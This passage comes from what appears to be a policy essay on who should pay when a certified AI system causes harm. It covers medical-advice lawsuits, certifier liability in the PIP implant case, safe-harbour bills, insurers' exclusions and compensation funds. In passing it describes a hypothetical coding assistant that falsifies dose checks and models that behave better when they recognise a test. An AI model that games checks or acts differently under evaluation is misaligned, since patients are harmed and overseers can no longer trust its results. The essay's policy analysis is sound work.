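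Two recently filed suits over medical advice are closer to the hospital example. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

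None of these suits is about a safety certificate. If one were, the certificate would probably help the developer but not decide the case, because American courts generally treat compliance with a safety standard as evidence of care, not proof of it.

Members of Congress want to make such claims easier. In October, House Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would help third parties sue AI developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). The SAFE AI Act would go further by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Two Democrats and a Republican outlined the bill on 19 November in Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and a discussion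 draft followed in early December.

The falsified dose check seems to fit that description, since the developer did not intend it and the patient was not a party to the contract. The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block dangerous models. The state would decide whether a system is safe enough, but the developer would still pay for the harm. In demining, by contrast, the authority that accepts the land usually also takes on the liability. The draft is not law, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

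### When does the certifier pay?

The EU directive does not list certifiers among the companies liable for defective products. Anyone seeking compensation from a certifier must use other national laws, which usually require proof of fault. The best-known attempt involved breast implants.

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Hundreds of thousands of women worldwide received PIP implants before French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. The company went bankrupt, so many of the women sought compensation from TÜV Rheinland, the German firm that had certified its quality system.

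Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland. The firm had made eight announced visits to the factory between 1998 and 2008, but never examined the business records or had the implants tested. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's Court of Justice what European law had required of the firm.

In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (February 2017), the EU Court of Justice ruled that a certifier of medical devices had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all necessary steps to find out. The court also said that certification exists to protect patients, and left national law to determine when a careless certifier must compensate them.

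National courts then reached different results about the same firm. The German court dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017 because TÜV Rheinland had seen no warning signs. In 2020 it confirmed that a certifier can in principle be liable to patients, and sent a health insurer's claim for the cost of its members' operations back to a lower court. French judges were stricter. The Court of Cassation reopened the litigation in 2018, reasoning that PIP's purchase records would have shown that it bought too little approved gel for the number of implants it made. The Paris Court of Appeal held in May 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

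An AI certifier would therefore be fairly safe from liability under the EU ruling as long as it follows the required procedure and sees nothing suspicious. It would be more exposed once it has a warning, such as a deployer's complaint about falsified checks or signs that the model behaves better when it recognises a test. This rule is weak because a certifier that looks less will see fewer warnings. For medical devices, legislators responded by requiring unannounced audits at least once every five years.

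American law has also let injured people sue those who vouch for a product. In *Hanberry v Hearst* (1969), a California court allowed a claim against the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given its seal of approval to a pair of slippery shoes. The publisher had not made or sold the shoes, but the buyer had relied on its claim that it had checked them. An injured hospital patient might find such a claim harder to make, having probably never seen the assistant's certificate.

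Most certifiers could not afford full liability for every defect they miss. In 2017 a court in Toulon ordered TÜV Rheinland to make interim payments of €3,000 each to 20,000 women, €60 million in total. The firm appealed. A certifier facing such sums might refuse all but the safest systems, or certify so narrowly that the certificate is useless. Liability for carelessness, backed by compulsory insurance, is more workable. The AI Act requires the outside bodies that assess high-risk systems to carry liability insurance unless their state assumes the liability. But most providers of such systems may assess themselves, in which case there is no certifier to sue.

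### Should certification protect the developer?

Some proposals would protect developers from lawsuits if they pass certification, which is known as a safe harbour. California's Senate Bill 813, introduced in 2025, would have let private bodies certify AI systems under state supervision and given certified developers a defence in injury cases, but the legislature did not pass it that year. The policy analyst Dean Ball similarly proposed that developers of the most advanced models accept oversight by private standard-setters in return for protection from claims over their users' misuse. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, also from 2025, would have protected developers whose products doctors, lawyers and other professionals use, if the developers published technical details and kept them up to date.

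Supporters argue that juries are poorly placed to judge a language model's design and that different juries will reach opposite verdicts on the same system, while experts can examine it before anyone is hurt. They also argue that developers can plan for the cost if they know what they have to do, and that a voluntary scheme needs some reward to attract members.

Opponents of a safe harbour mainly argue that it leaves developers no financial reason to look for faults beyond the required tests. If private certifiers compete for customers, developers may also choose the least demanding one. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for advanced AI, argues that developers should bear the cost of the risks they create, which a safe harbour would prevent.

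Much then depends on how good the certification is. If auditors miss as many harmful behaviours as AuditBench's automated auditor did, a legal shield would leave victims to bear the losses caused by many of the missed behaviours.

As a compromise, an AI law could match protection from liability to the depth of the review, as American law does for medical devices. In *Riegel v Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred most state-law claims over devices that had passed the Food and Drug Administration's full approval process, on which the agency spent an average of 1,200 hours per application. In 1996 the Court had refused such protection to devices cleared by a simpler procedure that took about 20 hours. But the protection for fully reviewed devices meant that the family of Charles Riegel, the patient in the 2008 case, could not recover damages for a ruptured catheter through the claims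 the Court barred.

Demining rules also protect an operator that followed the agreed procedure, but in principle the state then takes responsibility for the victim. The safe-harbour proposals offer the same protection without naming anyone to pay in the operator's place. An EU country could not adopt this protection for product liability, because the European Parliament and Council forbid national laws that limit or exclude a manufacturer's liability to an injured person.

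### Why insurers are excluding AI

A right to compensation is worth little if the developer cannot pay, and companies normally rely on insurance for large claims. However, the *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026.

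Insurers worry more about thousands of claims at once than about one large claim. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a 1% chance per year of a €500,000 claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about ten a year, or €5 million, and more than twenty would be very rare. If all the hospitals use the same assistant and a hidden flaw in it affects them all at once, the insurer faces a 1% chance of 1,000 claims, or €500 million, and a 99% chance of none. The average is still €5 million a year, but a small insurer could not survive a year with €500 million in claims.

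Other insurers see AI risk as a business opportunity. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and Armilla began selling cover for AI errors through the Lloyd's market in 2025. Such an insurer has to test a system before setting a price, so it acts as a certifier, and it pays if it misses a fault that leads to a claim. This gives it a better reason to look for faults than an auditor who receives the same fee whatever happens later. But it only has a reason to look for harms the policy covers, and no private insurer could pay for the worst catastrophes described in AI laws.

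The EU directive sets no ceiling on a developer's liability and does not require insurance. It requires the Commission to report, in an evaluation due by late 2030, on whether product liability insurance is available.

### Who could take over a certified system?

A state can take over liability for a cleared field because the field stays where it is and the clearance operator leaves. A certified AI system has no comparable handover, because its developer keeps updating it, deployers connect it to new tools, and copies run in countries whose governments had no part in the certificate. A state that accepted liability for all the copies would be responsible for changes and uses it does not control.

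Under the EU directive, the transfer of liability depends instead on who controls the system. A developer remains liable for new faults in its software as long as it can supply updates. If it loses that ability, it can escape liability for faults that arise later. A company that substantially modifies the system becomes its manufacturer. The original developer remains liable for ten years for faults that were present at release. Most undetected harmful behaviour comes from training and would already be present at release, so handing over the system would not end the developer's liability for it.

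The deployer is better placed to take on the risks of use. A hospital knows which programs the assistant repairs and can withdraw the assistant's permissions within minutes. Holding the hospital responsible is reasonable if it uses the assistant outside the certificate's scope or ignores a warning, but the hospital cannot inspect the assistant's training or run thousands of tests.

A compensation fund could cover losses that nobody else pays for. In the United States, a fund has compensated people injured by vaccines since 1988 without requiring proof of fault. It is financed by a tax of 75 cents for each disease a vaccine prevents, and in return the law protects manufacturers from many lawsuits. The EU directive lets member states use existing funds or create new ones for victims who cannot recover damages from anyone liable, preferably without public money.

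A levy on the coding assistant could be small. Its clean tests showed that it falsifies a check in fewer than one job in 20,000. If one falsified check in 1,000 caused a €500,000 injury, the expected cost would be at most 2.5 cents per job:

500,000 ÷ (20,000 × 1,000) = €0.025

A deployer running 10,000 jobs a day would pay about €91,000 a year. A flat levy would charge careful and careless developers the same, so the rate should fall with better testing and rise with claims.

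| Who pays | Effect on searching | Effect on reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, without proof of fault | Searches as long as it saves more in damages than it costs | May hide faults that victims could use as evidence |
| Developer, only if at fault | Searches as far as a court is likely to demand | Keeps records that show care, and may avoid others |
| Nobody, if the system is certified | Developer stops at the required tests | Developer hides later finds that could end its protection |
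| Deployer | Watches the system in use, but cannot search the model | May hide incidents |
| Certifier, if careless | Tests more thoroughly, or narrows the certificate | May be slow to admit a missed fault |
| State or flat-rate fund | Authority delays approval, and developer takes less care | Developer has less to fear from reporting |

Strict liability on the developer most clearly encourages the search for defects. Under the EU's version, a developer also gains nothing by remaining ignorant, because the defence for undiscoverable defects depends on what anyone could have found. The state could still pay victims first where a developer is slow to pay or insolvent, then recover the money, as Croatia can from a careless demining operator.

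Reporting is harder to encourage, because whoever pays for a fault has a reason to keep quiet about it. The directive removes some of that reason by providing that neither an update nor a recall proves by itself that the earlier version was defective. A developer can therefore correct every copy without automatically conceding claims for compensation. Since the 1970s, American pilots who promptly report an unintentional breach of the rules to a confidential system run by NASA have generally avoided a penalty. An AI authority could similarly waive fines for developers that report a fault promptly, while leaving injured people free to claim compensation.
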